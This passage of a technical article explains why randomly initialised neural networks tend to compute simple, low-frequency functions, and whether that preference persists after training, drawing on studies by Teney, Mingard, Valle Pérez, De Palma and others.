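| Tanh | $\tanh(z)$ | 50 | Much more complex |
| Gaussian | $e^{-z^2/2}$ | 30 | Much more complex |
| Sine | $\sin(z)$ | 20 | Much more complex |

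Random ReLU networks computed smooth, low-frequency functions at every depth and weight size. This goes beyond the near-constancy that Yang and Salman described, because the Fourier measure in the main text ignores a function's average value. A low score therefore means that any variation around that average is gradual.

Teney and colleagues also report that the complexity of random ReLU networks was essentially the same in every draw, as the first proposition requires. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution, but they measured something different. Teney and colleagues used a grid whose neighbouring points are very close together, whereas Mingard's seven-input networks have only the 128 corners of a cube as inputs, and rounding their outputs to yes or no can turn a small change in output into a different answer. Teney's complexity scale also runs up to something like white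 noise, which makes the differences among ReLU networks look small. For the other activation functions, Teney's main results are averages over draws, which don't show how much the scores vary between draws.

Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between activation functions comes largely from weights larger than those normally used at initialisation. They argue that large activations, which occur in trained networks, would have the same effect. However, Mingard and colleagues' tanh networks resembled ReLU networks at $\sigma_w=1$, so choosing tanh over ReLU may make little difference to the complexity of a network initialised at ordinary scale.

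The effect of depth also depends on the activation function and the size of the weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that going from two hidden layers to five and eight shifted the functions of their seven-input ReLU networks towards lower complexity. Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, analysed infinitely wide networks whose weights keep the variance the same in every layer. They found that ReLU networks stay concentrated on a few low frequencies at any depth and tanh networks become increasingly chaotic with depth, which agrees with the survey. But they found that GELU networks tend towards a constant, whereas in the survey these became slightly more complex with depth. Gaussian networks also tend towards a constant unless the activation function's input is multiplied by more than about 1.55, in which case extra layers make them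 chaotic. So Teney and colleagues' rule that depth raises complexity is most reliable for networks with large weights.

They changed other parts of the network as well:

- **Width.** The number of neurons per layer had no effect. Valle Pérez and colleagues had likewise argued that extra parameters should hardly change $P(f)$ once a network can express all the functions.
- **Layer normalisation.** This operation shifts and rescales the values in a layer to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Placed before each activation function, it removed the effect of weight size for all of them, because doubling a layer's weights and biases leaves the normalised values unchanged. Many networks then multiply the result by a trainable number, which can bring the effect back.
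- **Residual connections.** These add a layer's input to its output, so that part of the signal bypasses the activation function. They brought complexity down to some of the lowest levels in the survey for every activation function, at any depth.
- **Gating.** A gated layer multiplies each neuron's output by a second number between 0 and 1, which it computes from the same inputs with separate weights. Complexity then rose with depth and weight size even in ReLU networks.

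The size of the biases did not change the scores either, though it can affect which functions a network computes. Without biases, for example, Yang and Salman's erf networks cannot compute constant functions.

Teney and colleagues state that other weight distributions, including bell curves and long-tailed ones, give similar results, but the appendix they cite for this contains only experiments with trained networks. The comparison by Valle Pérez and colleagues supports the statement for ReLU networks, where the weights matter least.

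### A network without a frequency preference

In all these designs, low frequencies could in principle be favoured by anything made of neurons and trainable weights. To rule this out, Teney and colleagues built a network that has no preference among frequencies. It has one hidden layer of sine neurons, each of which produces one wave of the Fourier decomposition:

$$f(x)=\sum_k a_k\,\sin(\pi\,k\cdot x+\varphi_k).$$

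The frequencies $k$ are fixed input weights, the phases $\varphi_k$ are biases, and the amplitudes $a_k$ are output weights. Drawing the amplitudes from the same distribution for every $k$ makes all the frequencies equally strong on average, so the random functions look like white noise. Multiplying every amplitude by the same larger number doesn't change this, because it only stretches the output.

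This model, which Teney and colleagues call unbiased, is unbiased only in how it treats frequencies. Its Fourier complexity is always close to that of noise, so it has a very high preferred complexity in the sense of the first proposition.

Teney and colleagues then trained it by gradient descent on 40% of the pixels of a 64 × 64 photograph, with a pixel's position as the input and its brightness as the output. It fitted those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the remaining pixels looked essentially random. The model does not tie a pixel's brightness to that of its neighbours, so fitting the training pixels does not help it predict the pixels between them.

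The sine model differs from an ordinary MLP in more than its frequency preference, because its input weights stay fixed during training while an MLP's can change. The model is therefore weaker evidence about why MLPs generalise, but it is still proof that a trainable network can lack a bias towards low frequencies.

### Which networks the results cover

Whether an untrained network computes a simple function depends on its components and the scale of its weights. Plain ReLU networks compute simple functions over the whole range of weight scales that Teney and colleagues tested, and tanh networks do so when their weights are small. Quantum neural networks, which run on quantum circuits, also vary. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) reports that one way of feeding in the data gives functions about as complex as random ones, while other ways give a distribution like that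 of ordinary networks.

Teney and colleagues suspect that ReLU, residual connections and layer normalisation became popular partly because they favour simple functions. The usual explanation is that they make training numerically easier. Sampling random weights can't distinguish between these explanations, because the components may have both effects.

The survey is also narrow, because most of its networks are small and have two inputs. The exceptions are an untrained language model and some two-layer networks for images of digits. In the image networks, complexity rose with the prefactor for tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, as it did in the two-input networks. The image experiments tested only the effect of scale, so the effects of depth, gating and residual connections on random networks with image inputs remain largely unmeasured.

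## Why do most random weights give simple functions?

Surveys of random networks show which architectures favour simple functions, but they don't explain why. Some theorists start from a general result about simple procedures with random inputs, which predicts how a bias towards simplicity would depend on complexity but not whether the bias exists. Others calculate how similar a random network's outputs are for different inputs, which shows where the bias comes from.

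### A general limit on complex outputs

Suppose a computer runs a program made of random bits. Any particular program of length $\ell$ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so an output $x$ whose shortest program has $K(x)$ bits appears with probability at least $2^{-K(x)}$. In 1974 Leonid Levin proved that the probability can't be much higher, so simple outputs are exponentially more likely than complex ones.

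Levin's theorem applies to computers that can run any program. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a weaker version for ordinary input-output maps. Someone who knows the map can run every input through it, count how often each output occurs, and give shorter code words to more common outputs. A standard code of this kind needs about $\log_2(1/P(x))$ bits for an output $x$ with probability $P(x)$. The code word is a description of $x$, so a likely output must have a short description, at least for someone who knows the map.

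To get a usable formula, Dingle and colleagues add five conditions:

- The map has a short description compared with its outputs, so that knowing the map is little help in describing a particular output.
- There are many more inputs than outputs.
- There are many outputs.
- The map is non-linear, because a linear map cannot favour any output.
- The map does not produce many outputs like the digits of π, which are simple but look random to a compression algorithm.

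The bound is then

$$P(x)\lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x)-b},$$

where $\tilde K$ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, such as the LZ score, and the constants $a>0$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on $x$. Some later papers write $+b$, which only reverses the sign of the constant.

For a neural network, the relevant map is the parameter-function map, which takes a random list of weights as input and outputs a whole function. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that this map meets the conditions. Its description is short because the procedure only has to read the weights, put them into the architecture and evaluate the network on every input. The argument is sound for large numbers of inputs, where a typical function's description is far longer than the procedure's. It is weaker for their seven-input network, whose functions are only 128 bits long, because a program that runs a neural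 network would be longer than that in any ordinary programming language. Dingle and colleagues conjecture that the bound holds far outside the range in which they can prove it.

They also give an example in which the map is too complex. They filled a 32 × 32 table with random values of 1 and −1 and used it to turn 32 input bits into 32 output bits, much as a layer of neurons would. Fewer than 0.1% of the outputs accounted for over half of the inputs, so the map was strongly biased, but an output's probability had no relation to its complexity. When they instead built the table by repeating one simple row, shifted by one place each time, simple outputs became more likely. The table is a fixed part of the map, whereas a network's weights are the random input to the parameter-function map, so having many weights does not make that map complex.

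The bound does not prove that networks are biased towards simple functions, because it would also hold if all $N$ possible outputs were equally likely. Each output would then have probability $1/N$, and the bound is about $1/N$ at the highest complexity and higher everywhere else. Yang and Salman found such a case in a deep erf network, where every odd function was equally likely even though the network's procedure is as short as that of a ReLU network.

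Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, also criticise arguments of this type for presupposing a bias. They add that the bound depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network, so it may miss differences between architectures. Which systems show a simplicity bias "has yet to be determined", according to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024).

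### Counting the functions at each level

The bound is about individual functions, but a network's preferred complexity also depends on how many functions there are at each level of complexity. About $2^K$ functions have complexity $K$, because the number of possible descriptions doubles with each extra bit. If each of these functions has a probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, their total probability is

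$$P(K)\propto 2^{K}\cdot 2^{-\alpha K}=2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

Small changes in $\alpha$ have large effects:

| $\alpha$ | Effect on total probability of raising $K$ by 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 (all functions equally likely) | multiplied by $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$ |
| 0.8 | multiplied by $2^{20}$, about a million |
| 1 | unchanged |
| 1.2 | divided by about a million |

At $\alpha=0.8$, any particular function with $K=20$ is $2^{80}$ times as likely as any particular function with $K=120$, yet random draws produce functions with $K=120$ a million times as often as functions with $K=20$.

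The Zipf law that Valle Pérez and colleagues found corresponds to $\alpha=1$, provided that simpler functions rank closer to the top. Functions of complexity $K$ then occupy roughly ranks $2^K$ to $2^{K+1}$. Each of these ranges has the same total probability, so the probability distribution over complexity is flat.

This matches the nearly flat spread that Mingard and colleagues (2025) measured for ten-layer tanh networks at $\sigma_w=1$. At $\sigma_w=8$, where most draws were complex, they found a factor of $10^{25}$, or about $2^{83}$, between the simplest functions and the average one. Over a range of 128 bits, this gives an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.65.

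They found a similar effect with images. They drew random weights 20,000 times for ten-layer tanh networks and used the critical sample ratio to measure the complexity of the resulting functions on 1,000 handwritten digits. Raising $\sigma_w$ from 1 to 2 made complex functions much more likely.

Counting explains why the exponent matters so much, but not why it is close to 1 in one network and much lower in another. That difference depends on what the layers do to their inputs.

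### What larger weights do

ReLU has the property that $\phi(\lambda z)=\lambda\,\phi(z)$ for any positive $\lambda$. In a network without biases, multiplying all the weights in each of $L$ layers by $\lambda$ therefore gives

$$f(x;\lambda\theta)=\lambda^{L} f(x;\theta).$$

Scaling up all the weights of a ReLU network without biases multiplies its output by the same factor at every input. The output's sign stays the same, so a yes-or-no classifier doesn't change, and neither does the function's Fourier complexity. With biases, this result is only approximate, because scaling the weights alone makes the biases relatively smaller. GELU doesn't have this property exactly, but it becomes more like ReLU as its inputs grow, so larger weights affect it only slightly.

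A sine neuron computes $\sin(awx)$, where the factor $a$ multiplies the weight $w$ and so changes the frequency. If $w=\pi$ and $x$ runs from −1 to 1, the neuron goes through one cycle when $a=1$ and ten when $a=10$. Adding a second layer gives $\sin(aw_2\sin(aw_1x))$, whose steepest slope is $a^2w_1w_2$, so multiplying both weights by ten makes the function up to a hundred times as steep. A single tanh neuron can only rise or fall once, however large its weight, but larger weights make the change more abrupt, and later layers can combine many abrupt changes into an irregular function. Depth and weight size reinforce each other in this way in the survey by Teney and colleagues, who also attribute the effect of weight size to whether rescaling an activation function's input only rescales its output.

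This argument explains why the complexity of ReLU networks hardly depends on weight size, but not why that complexity is low, since rescaling the weights would leave a complicated function just as complicated.

### Ordered and chaotic networks

*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) follows two similar inputs through a very wide random network. In every layer, each input produces a list of totals, one per neuron. The correlation between the two lists is 1 if they are identical up to scale, and 0 if they are unrelated. In a wide network, the correlation in one layer almost completely determines the correlation in the next.

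Whether similar inputs move together or apart depends on

$$\chi=\sigma_w^2\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q}\,z)\big]^2\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz,$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function and $q$ is the average squared total, which for tanh settles at a fixed value after a few layers. The squared distance between two nearby points grows by a factor of about $\chi$ in each layer. If $\chi$ is below 1, the network is in the ordered regime and nearby inputs become more alike. If it is above 1, the network is in the chaotic regime and they become less alike. Poole and colleagues sent a circle of inputs through random tanh networks. With large weights the circle turned into a tangle, whose curvature grew exponentially with depth but not with width.

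For tanh networks without biases, the boundary between the ordered and chaotic regimes is at $\sigma_w=1$, and biases move it higher. The tanh networks with a nearly flat spread over complexity were therefore at the boundary or in the ordered regime, while those with $\sigma_w=8$ were far into the chaotic regime with biases of any moderate size.

ReLU networks behave differently. The slope of ReLU is 1 for half of the totals and 0 for the rest, so each layer multiplies the squared distance between nearby points by $\sigma_w^2/2$. Without biases, it multiplies the squared size of the totals by the same amount, so the points do not move apart relative to their size. The correlation $\rho$ between any two inputs changes from one layer to the next according to

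$$\rho_{\text{next}}=\frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+(\pi-\arccos\rho)\,\rho\Big),$$

which does not contain $\sigma_w$. Two unrelated inputs, with $\rho=0$, have a correlation of 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.87 after ten. The probability that the network gives them different yes-or-no answers is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, which falls from 50% to 16% over those ten layers. ReLU networks are simple because each layer makes the responses to different inputs more alike, whatever the size of the weights.

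The outputs of an infinitely wide network follow a joint bell curve, so these correlations determine the whole prior over functions. If the outputs are uncorrelated, the yes-or-no answers are independent coin tosses and every function is equally likely. If they are perfectly correlated, all the answers agree and the function is constant. Ordinary networks fall between these extremes, partly because they are not deep enough to reach either. Poole and colleagues found that correlations in tanh networks take about 20 layers to settle.

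In a 2019 paper, Mingard and colleagues used this theory, which Schoenholz and colleagues had developed further, to explain the unbiased erf network. As depth increases in the chaotic regime, all pairs of inputs except exact opposites become uncorrelated, which leaves every odd function equally likely. In the 2019 paper's experiments with tanh networks, adding layers weakened the bias in the chaotic regime. In the ordered regime, it made constant functions more common, so the bias becomes excessive at great depth.

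### Proofs that a bias exists

Mingard and colleagues also proved that the simplest possible network has a bias. A perceptron is a single neuron that outputs 1 if its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Their theorem covers perceptrons with $n$ inputs of 0 or 1, no bias term, and weights whose signs are random and independent of their sizes. If $t$ is the number of input combinations for which the perceptron outputs 1, then

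$$P(t)=2^{-n}\qquad\text{for } t=0,1,\dots,2^n-1.$$

The case of two inputs shows how the proof works. Suppose the first weight is larger in size than the second. The four possible combinations of signs then give four different values of $t$:

| Sign of $w_1$ | Sign of $w_2$ | Inputs with output 1 | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 01, 10, 11 | 3 |
| + | − | 10, 11 | 2 |
| − | + | 01 | 1 |
| − | − | none | 0 |

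The signs are equally likely, so the values of $t$ are too. Mingard and colleagues show that this holds for any number of inputs and almost any sizes of weight.

A random perceptron with seven binary inputs has a 1/128 probability of computing the function that always outputs 0, compared with $2^{-128}$ if all functions were equally likely. Let $t$ be the number of the 128 possible inputs for which a function outputs 1. The same total probability of 1/128 is split among seven functions at $t=1$ and far more at $t=64$. About 96% of functions picked uniformly would have $t$ between 53 and 75, but only 18% of random perceptrons do. Functions with very small or very large $t$ are simple because one can describe them by listing the few inputs whose output differs from the rest.

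Functions with the same $t$ were not equally common either. In samples of seven-input perceptrons with $t=64$, the most common functions were the seven that copy one of the input bits. Mingard and colleagues conjecture that the weights tend to have to satisfy more complicated sets of inequalities to produce complex functions, and that these sets are probably satisfied in a smaller part of weight space.

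A perceptron with seven inputs can compute at most $2^{49}$ of the $2^{128}$ possible functions, and some of its simplicity comes from this limit. A second theorem covers infinitely wide ReLU networks, which don't have this limit. For any set of inputs, adding a ReLU layer never raises the average entropy of the outputs, which measures how evenly they are split between 0s and 1s, and usually lowers it. This holds for networks with no biases or large ones, and for networks with small biases once they have enough layers. The entropy falls because of the rise in correlation described above. With enough layers, nearly every random network outputs all 0s or all 1s.

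Both theorems are about how unbalanced a function's outputs are, which is a narrow kind of simplicity. A function that copies one input bit is very simple even though its outputs are perfectly balanced. The first theorem also depends on coding the inputs as 0 and 1. If they are −1 and 1, a perceptron without a bias term always gives opposite answers to opposite inputs, so exactly half of its outputs are 1. Mingard and colleagues regard this as a special case, because adding layers or biases brings back the preference for unbalanced functions. They found the same preference when they tested random four-layer convolutional networks with ReLU on digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

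De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved something about how the answer varies between similar inputs. They considered wide ReLU networks that classify strings of $n$ bits, and asked how many bits one must flip to change a network's answer. If one chooses the best bits to flip, the average number for large $n$ is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi\ln n}}.$$

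If one flips bits at random, the average number of flips grows in proportion to $n$. For a function picked uniformly from all possible functions, the averages are one and two.

A rough version of their argument explains the difference between the two results. Flipping one bit changes the output by about $2/\sqrt n$ of its typical size. Random flips partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of their number, and it takes about $n/4$ of them to reverse the output's sign. Choosing the most effective bit each time makes all the changes push in the same direction, so far fewer flips are enough. In simulations with two hidden layers, De Palma and colleagues found that it took about $n/3$ random flips on average to change the answer. For a black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels, that is about 260 random flips, compared with four or five well-chosen ones.

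The results also apply to other activation functions, but with a different constant. The general formula is $\sqrt{n/(2\pi F'(1)\ln n)}$, where $F'(1)$ measures how fast nearby inputs become uncorrelated over the whole network. $F'(1)$ is at most 1 for ReLU, but for tanh in the chaotic regime it can grow exponentially with depth. If it doubles with every layer, ten layers make the distance 32 times smaller. For the 784-pixel image, the formula then gives less than one flip, so it guarantees nothing at that size.

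De Palma and colleagues' theorem also shows that random networks do not favour every function with a short description. Parity has one, but its output changes whenever a single bit flips, so its probability in a random ReLU network is exponentially small in $n$. This is consistent with Dingle's bound, which limits how common complex functions can be but does not require simple ones to be common. Random networks directly favour functions that give similar outputs for similar inputs. Most such functions are compressible, which explains why LZ complexity tracks a function's probability so well.

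### One characteristic complexity or a wide spread?

A flat spread over complexity still has to be reconciled with the nearly constant complexity that Teney and colleagues found among random ReLU networks. The activation function cannot explain the conflict, because *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023, preprint) describes the ReLU system as nearly identical to the tanh one. The range of the complexity scale can't be the whole explanation either, since both scales run from constant functions to something like random noise.

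Rounding the outputs to yes or no probably matters more. The four-bit functions $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+5$, $x_1-0.5$ and $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4-1.5$ are all linear, and with real-valued outputs on a fine grid they would have almost the same low complexity. If a positive output means yes, the first is always yes, the second is yes only when the first bit is 1, and the third is yes only when at least two bits are 1. Their LZ scores are then 4, 12 and 18. Rounding turns differences in the height and direction of a slope, which barely affect Teney's measures, into differences in complexity.

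The wide spacing of Mingard's inputs adds to this effect, since even the closest differ in one of their seven bits. If the bits are coded as −1 and 1, the correlation between two such inputs is only 5/7, and even a random perceptron without a bias term gives them different answers about a quarter of the time. A function can be smooth on the scale of the whole input space and still look irregular when sampled only at the corners.

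These differences could explain most of the conflict, but neither group tested them. A direct test would score the same random ReLU networks twice, once from their real-valued outputs on a fine grid and once from their yes-or-no outputs at the corners. If the explanation is right, the first proposition of neural redshift should hold for ReLU networks on the first measure and fail on the second. Image classifiers are closer to the second case because they give discrete labels to inputs that are far apart. A single number $c$ may therefore describe them poorly even when it describes the underlying smooth function well.

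## Does complexity at initialisation predict complexity after training?

To find out whether differences in complexity persist after training, researchers have to train several networks on the same data and measure each one's complexity before and after. Teney and colleagues did this with small networks that learn a picture. Mingard and colleagues used functions of seven bits, a setting small enough to calculate how complex the trained networks should be.

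### Fitting a picture from some of its pixels

A coordinate network learns a single picture by mapping each pixel's position to its brightness. Researchers train it on some of the pixels and then evaluate it at every position. The resulting picture is the table of outputs used to compute the Fourier measure. All networks that fit the training pixels agree on those pixels, so any difference in complexity between them comes from how they fill in the rest.

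Teney and colleagues trained networks on a random 40% of the pixels (about 1,640) in a 64 × 64 version of "cameraman", a standard test photograph with both plain areas and sharp detail. The networks were MLPs with three layers of 64 neurons, trained with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They differed only in their activation function and the size of their initial weights.

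The networks with ReLU and similar activations smoothed out much of the detail and favoured large uniform regions, but still produced sharp edges where these were needed to fit the training pixels. With tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, the result depended heavily on the initial weights, and large weights produced high-frequency patterns in the finished picture. In the most extreme case, the sine model with no frequency preference filled the missing pixels with what looked like noise.

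A second target constrained the networks less. It was the sum of two sine waves at right angles, one with twice the frequency of the other, and the training pixels were only the peaks and troughs. Such sparse points do little to determine the values between them. In one dimension, for example, $\sin(\pi k x)$ is zero at every whole number $x$ for any whole number $k$, so a flat line and a rapid oscillation fit those points equally well. ReLU networks learned low-frequency functions, while sine networks learned high-frequency ones. ReLU networks also gave the most consistent results across initial weight sizes.

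Teney and colleagues then trained networks on only one in nine of the photograph's pixels (about 455) and tracked the networks' Fourier complexity throughout. Networks with ReLU and similar activations started at low complexity whatever the size of their initial weights, and became more complex as they fitted the pixels. With the other activations, larger initial weights gave higher complexity at the start and end of training.

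These results agree with the second proposition. Teney and colleagues describe the correlation between complexity before and after training as strong, but they show it in pictures and plots and give no correlation coefficient. The main groups visibly keep their order after training, but it is much harder to judge how often two similar networks swap places.

### Shuffling the trained weights

A trained network can be complex because training changed the size of its weights or because training arranged them in a precise pattern. To separate these two effects, Teney and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each layer of trained networks. Shuffling keeps each layer's weight values but removes the arrangement that training produced, so the result is a random network whose weights come from the trained distribution instead of the initial one.

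| Activation | Before training | After training | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar | Low for every initial weight size | Higher | Back to the low starting level |
| Tanh, Gaussian, sine | Higher with larger initial weights | Higher with larger initial weights | Above the starting level |

In ReLU networks, all the added complexity depended on the precise arrangement of the weights. In the other networks, some of it remained after shuffling, so that part must come from changes in the weights' values. Teney and colleagues attribute it to the weights' magnitudes, but shuffling also preserves their signs, so a layer whose weights have become mostly positive stays that way.

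The average size of the weights changed little during training, but their distribution went from uniform to long-tailed as more weights became very large. Tanh and sine networks are sensitive to large weights, which explains why they stay more complex after shuffling. Shuffled ReLU networks had low complexity despite the long tails, which agrees with Teney and colleagues' statement that long-tailed random weights give similar results to uniform ones.

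For tanh and sine networks, training changes the preferred complexity because it changes the distribution of weights. A score at initialisation can still rank these networks correctly if training preserves the order of their weight sizes. In these runs the average weight size hardly changed, so networks that started with large weights also finished with large weights. A training method that shrinks large weights could remove this difference, and Das and colleagues argue that many ordinary methods erase the influence of the initial scale.

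The same reasoning may explain why SIREN, a coordinate network with sine activations, works well only with carefully chosen initial weights. Teney and colleagues think these weights set the network's preferred complexity to match the frequencies typical of natural images.

### Limits of the picture experiments

The formula $C(f^*)=g(c)$ can't be right as written, because trained complexity also depends on the data. If the training set contained all 4,096 pixels, every network that fitted them would produce the same outputs and so have the same complexity, which would make $g$ flat. If it contained no pixels, the network wouldn't change, so its complexity would still be $c$. So $g$ must depend on the amount of training data, even for a single picture. The picture experiments can detect a carry-over only because they withhold most of the pixels.

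Teney and colleagues give a more plausible rule in words, that the trained function departs from the preferred level "just enough to fit the training points". Their experiments can't support a claim this strong. To check it, they would have to find the function closest to the preferred complexity among all those that fit the pixels, and compare it with the trained network.

When trained on the same pixels, the ReLU networks learned visibly different pictures depending on the size of their initial weights. The formula predicts that they should have ended up equally complex, because their complexity before training was the same for all initial weight sizes. Teney and colleagues call this surprising and believe that large initial weights made it difficult for the optimiser to reach a complex solution.

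That explanation is plausible, although they didn't test it. In the runs whose weights they plotted, the networks had three hidden layers and an output layer, and all biases started at zero. Multiplying the initial weights of such a ReLU network by ten multiplies its output by $10^4$ without changing the shape of the function, so the optimiser starts with very large errors. If the explanation is right, the initial weight size affected the trained function through the size of the output, which the complexity measures are designed to exclude. The ranking by preferred complexity would then hold only between networks that train about equally well.

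A similar doubt applies to the comparison between activation functions. Teney and colleagues report one learning rate, 0.02, for the networks trained on 40% of the pixels. A rate that suits ReLU may not suit sine, so some of the difference between the resulting pictures could come from optimisation. The evidence is also limited to one photograph and one wave pattern, each with only two inputs.

### Seven-bit functions at two weight scales

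Mingard and colleagues varied the initialisation scale of a fixed architecture with ten layers of 40 tanh neurons. At $\sigma_w=1$ the random networks are spread almost evenly over LZ complexity, and at $\sigma_w=8$ most of them are complex. If the second proposition holds between initialisation scales, the $\sigma_w=8$ networks should still be more complex than the $\sigma_w=1$ networks after both are trained on the same target.

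They chose target functions at many levels of complexity. For each target, they picked 64 of the 128 possible inputs at random, trained a network until it first got all 64 right, and scored the function it then computed on all 128 inputs. They repeated this 1,000 times, with new initial weights and a new choice of 64 inputs each time. The results were similar when they used the same 64 inputs for all 1,000 runs.

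Training preserved the order of complexity. At $\sigma_w=1$ the most common trained function was typically simpler than the target, while at $\sigma_w=8$ the trained functions were typically more complex. The $\sigma_w=1$ networks also made far fewer mistakes on the other 64 inputs when the target was simple, but both groups did badly on very complex targets.

The separation was even clearer in an experiment with 100 training inputs. Constant functions have an LZ score of 7 on this scale, and the highest score Mingard and colleagues observed among random strings was 179. In 10,000 samples of trained networks, none at $\sigma_w=8$ scored below about 70, and none at $\sigma_w=1$ scored above about 70. All these networks had the same architecture and fitted the same kind of data perfectly, with only 28 answers left undetermined.

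### From the prior to a prediction

Mingard and colleagues went further and calculated how often trained networks should reach each level of complexity. They began with Bayes' rule, which combines the prior probability of a function $f$ with the evidence from a training set $S$:

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}.$$

The result $P(f\mid S)$ is called the posterior. Here $P(S\mid f)$ is 1 if $f$ gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit, which is the chance that an untrained network with random weights fits the training set. Since $P(S)$ is the same for every function, the functions that fit keep their relative probabilities from the prior, and all others have posterior probability 0.

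Suppose only two functions fit the training data. Function A has a prior probability of $2^{-10}$ and function B has a prior probability of $2^{-20}$, so random weights produce A 1,024 times as often as B. Once all other functions are ruled out, A is still 1,024 times as likely as B, so its probability is 99.9%. A function that gets even one training example wrong has a probability of zero, even if random weights produce it far more often than A.

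The number of complex functions that fit the data also matters. If 1,024 functions, each as rare as B, fit the data as well, together they are as likely as A, so half of the trained networks would compute one of them.

To turn this into a prediction about SGD, one has to assume that training finds each function about as often as random sampling would if it kept only the networks that fit the training data. In the *Supplementary Information* to the paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which this was roughly true for several architectures and datasets.

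The next step is to average over training sets. Let $\epsilon(f)$ be the share of all 128 inputs on which $f$ disagrees with the target. The chance that $f$ gets one random example right is $1-\epsilon(f)$, and the chance that it gets $m$ of them right is about $(1-\epsilon(f))^m$. The average posterior is then

$$\langle P(f\mid S)\rangle_m\approx\frac{P(f)\,(1-\epsilon(f))^m}{\langle P(S)\rangle_m}.$$

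This replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages, which is accurate if $P(S)$ varies little from one training set to another.

There are too many functions to apply the formula to each one, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity:

$$\langle P(K\mid S)\rangle_m\;\propto\; P(K)\,\big\langle(1-\epsilon_K)^m\big\rangle_5.$$

$P(K)$ is the share of random-weight networks that have complexity $K$. The second factor measures how well functions of complexity $K$ can match the target. It averages over only the five functions of that complexity with the fewest errors, because a function's chance of fitting falls quickly as its errors increase. The search for these functions covered every function that differs from the target in up to five answers, about 276 million in all, and a sample of those that differ in more.

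The following invented numbers show how the two factors interact. The target has medium complexity. The best simple function disagrees with it on 10% of inputs, and the best complex function on 5%. One prior is flat, and the other weights simple, medium and complex functions in the ratio 1 : 1,000 : 1,000,000.

| | Simple | Medium (target) | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of fitting 64 examples | 0.0012 | 1 | 0.038 |
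| Posterior with the flat prior, 64 examples | 0.1% | 96.3% | 3.6% |
| Posterior with the steep prior, 64 examples | almost 0 | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| Posterior with the steep prior, 100 examples | almost 0 | 14% | 86% |

Trained networks end up near the target's complexity with the flat prior, but nearly all are too complex with the steep one, because so many functions are complex that some fit the data by luck. More data gradually corrects this. Mingard and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained networks with a different loss function. Larger training sets had more effect at $\sigma_w=4$ and $\sigma_w=8$ than at $\sigma_w=1$.

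### How well the prediction fits

The formula's first factor comes from untrained networks and its second depends only on the target and the number of examples, so neither describes SGD. Even so, Mingard and colleagues show that the predicted distributions matched the main features of the measured ones at both scales, for three targets and several sizes of training set. The appendix to their preprint covers eight targets, with LZ scores from 31.5 to 143.5. The predictions changed little when based on the single best function at each complexity, or the best 50, instead of the best five.

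The agreement is impressive because the formula relies on two crude approximations. It treats all functions of a given complexity as if they matched the target as well as the best five do. It also treats the training examples as independent draws that can repeat, although the 64 training inputs are all different. A function with one wrong answer out of 128 has a 50% chance of fitting all the training examples, but the formula gives 61%. With eight wrong answers, the chance is 0.3%, but the formula gives 1.6%. However, both approximations affect only the second factor, which is the same at $\sigma_w=1$ and $\sigma_w=8$, so they can't cause the predicted difference between the two scales.

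Mingard and colleagues do not derive the grouped formula but justify it by its success, which they show mostly through pairs of histograms for readers to compare. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer asked twice for a statistical test of how similar the histograms are, and the published paper refers to a supplementary figure with quantitative measures.

A second check doesn't depend on the grouped formula. Mingard and colleagues approximated the exact posterior of a Gaussian process, the limit of very wide networks. They sampled from it by training only the last layer of networks with 16,384 neurons per layer, leaving the other layers at their random initial values. They compared these with ordinary networks, 64 neurons wide, in which they trained every layer. The two kinds of network gave similar distributions of complexity for three targets and training sets of 32, 64 and 100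 inputs, and both distributions resembled the prediction.

This check also addresses part of another reviewer's objection, that the small network and its seven inputs are "extremely unrealistic". Mingard and colleagues reply in the same *Peer Review File* that the much wider networks behave similarly, and that their small network can already compute all $2^{128}$ functions and easily overfits. This deals well with the size of the network but not with the size of the input space. The small network has only 128 possible inputs and trains on half of them, which isn't true of a network that classifies photographs.

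### Simple functions that networks rarely compute

The prediction uses the whole prior over functions, or at least the part of it that $P(K)$ captures. A complexity score contains less information, and the difference is visible in some functions. Mingard and colleagues trained networks with $\sigma_w=1$ on functions of five bits, using 16 of the 32 inputs. One target had the output string 0011 repeated eight times, so it copies the fourth bit. Another had 1001 repeated eight times, so it outputs 1 when the last two bits are equal.

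Both strings are simple by the LZ measure, but the networks learned the first function well and had much more trouble with the second. The second function's low complexity did not help, because random networks hardly ever compute it, and it never appeared in $10^8$ random draws. Parity on five bits was harder still, and the trained networks did worse on it than guessing.

These failures fit the idea that the prior carries over to trained networks, but they suggest that LZ complexity doesn't fully describe that prior. More data can overcome the failures. When trained on 100 seven-bit inputs, the same kind of network learned both parity and the function that compares the last two bits.

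### Handwritten digits and photographs

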